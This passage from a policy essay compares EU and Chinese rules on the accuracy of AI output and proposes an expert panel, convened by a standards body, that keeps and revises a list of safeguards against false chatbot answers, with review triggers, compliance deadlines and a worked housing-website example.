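The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare that level in the instructions. The standard for compliance depends partly on the state of the art, so it can become stricter without a new law. These requirements do not apply to most general chatbots or to the housing website.

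A declared accuracy level would also mean less for a general chatbot than for the housing website, whose answers can be checked against the Rental Code. Wachter and colleagues point out that eliminating all false and half-true answers before release would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required the output to be true and accurate. Because the final version requires effort rather than a result, the Hangzhou court had to work out how much effort was enough.

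None of these four documents sets a maximum rate of false statements. Their general wording keeps them from going out of date, but a company that reads all of them still won't know whether it must check its system's answers against the text the system retrieved.

### A review procedure

A short public list that experts revise regularly could answer that question. No body maintains one now, so the following is a proposal.

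A standards body such as NIST should convene a panel to review the list of safeguards. The panel should include independent testers, developers, large and small deployers, insurers and people who represent users, and members should not vote on their own products. To keep large companies from making their own practices the standard, the panel should add a safeguard only if measurements show that it prevents more harm than it costs. The list should describe what each safeguard must do, such as "compare each answer with the retrieved text", without naming products. Courts could still disagree with the panel about what counts as reasonable care.

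The panel meets every six months. The EU plans to evaluate its directive by December 2030 and then every five years, which may suit a general law but is far too slow for a list of techniques. Even an annual review based on journal articles would often rely on tests of models that are more than two years old by the next review. The panel should therefore accept preprints and pay to rerun the most important tests on current models. Each entry on the list lapses after a year unless new tests justify renewing it.

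**What triggers an earlier change.** The panel meets within 30 days if one of these things happens:

- Two independent tests on current models show that a safeguard not on the list is worth its cost.
- Companies report several serious injuries that the listed safeguards should have prevented but did not.
- Tests with a listed safeguard switched off show that the error it targets has fallen below the break-even rate.
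- A tester replaces or substantially changes a benchmark on which an entry relies.

The time companies get to comply should depend on how much work the change takes. The periods below are judgments, and the panel could shorten them where people's health is at stake.

| Change | Time to comply |
|---|---|
| Blocking a specific false claim after credible notice | 7 days |
| New instructions or a more specific warning | 30 days |
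| Adding a lookup or a comparison to an existing product | 90 days |
| Changing how a developer trains its models | The next major release, within 12 months at most |

During the longer periods, a company should use whatever temporary measure is available, such as a note that it has not checked a citation.

A company that leaves out a listed safeguard after the deadline would have to prove that it had an equally good substitute or that the safeguard would not have helped its users. Following the list would count in a company's favour, but would not protect it if its own logs showed that a listed safeguard was failing.

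Suppose that on 1 March the panel adds to its list the safeguard of comparing answers with the retrieved text. The housing website's operator has until 30 May to install it. A tenant who receives a false answer about Section 14 on 15 May can't rely on the list, although she can still argue that the comparison was already cheap and effective. If she receives the same answer on 15 June, the operator has to explain why the website made no comparison. The entry lapses a year after the panel added it unless someone has shown that current models still misstate the texts they retrieve.
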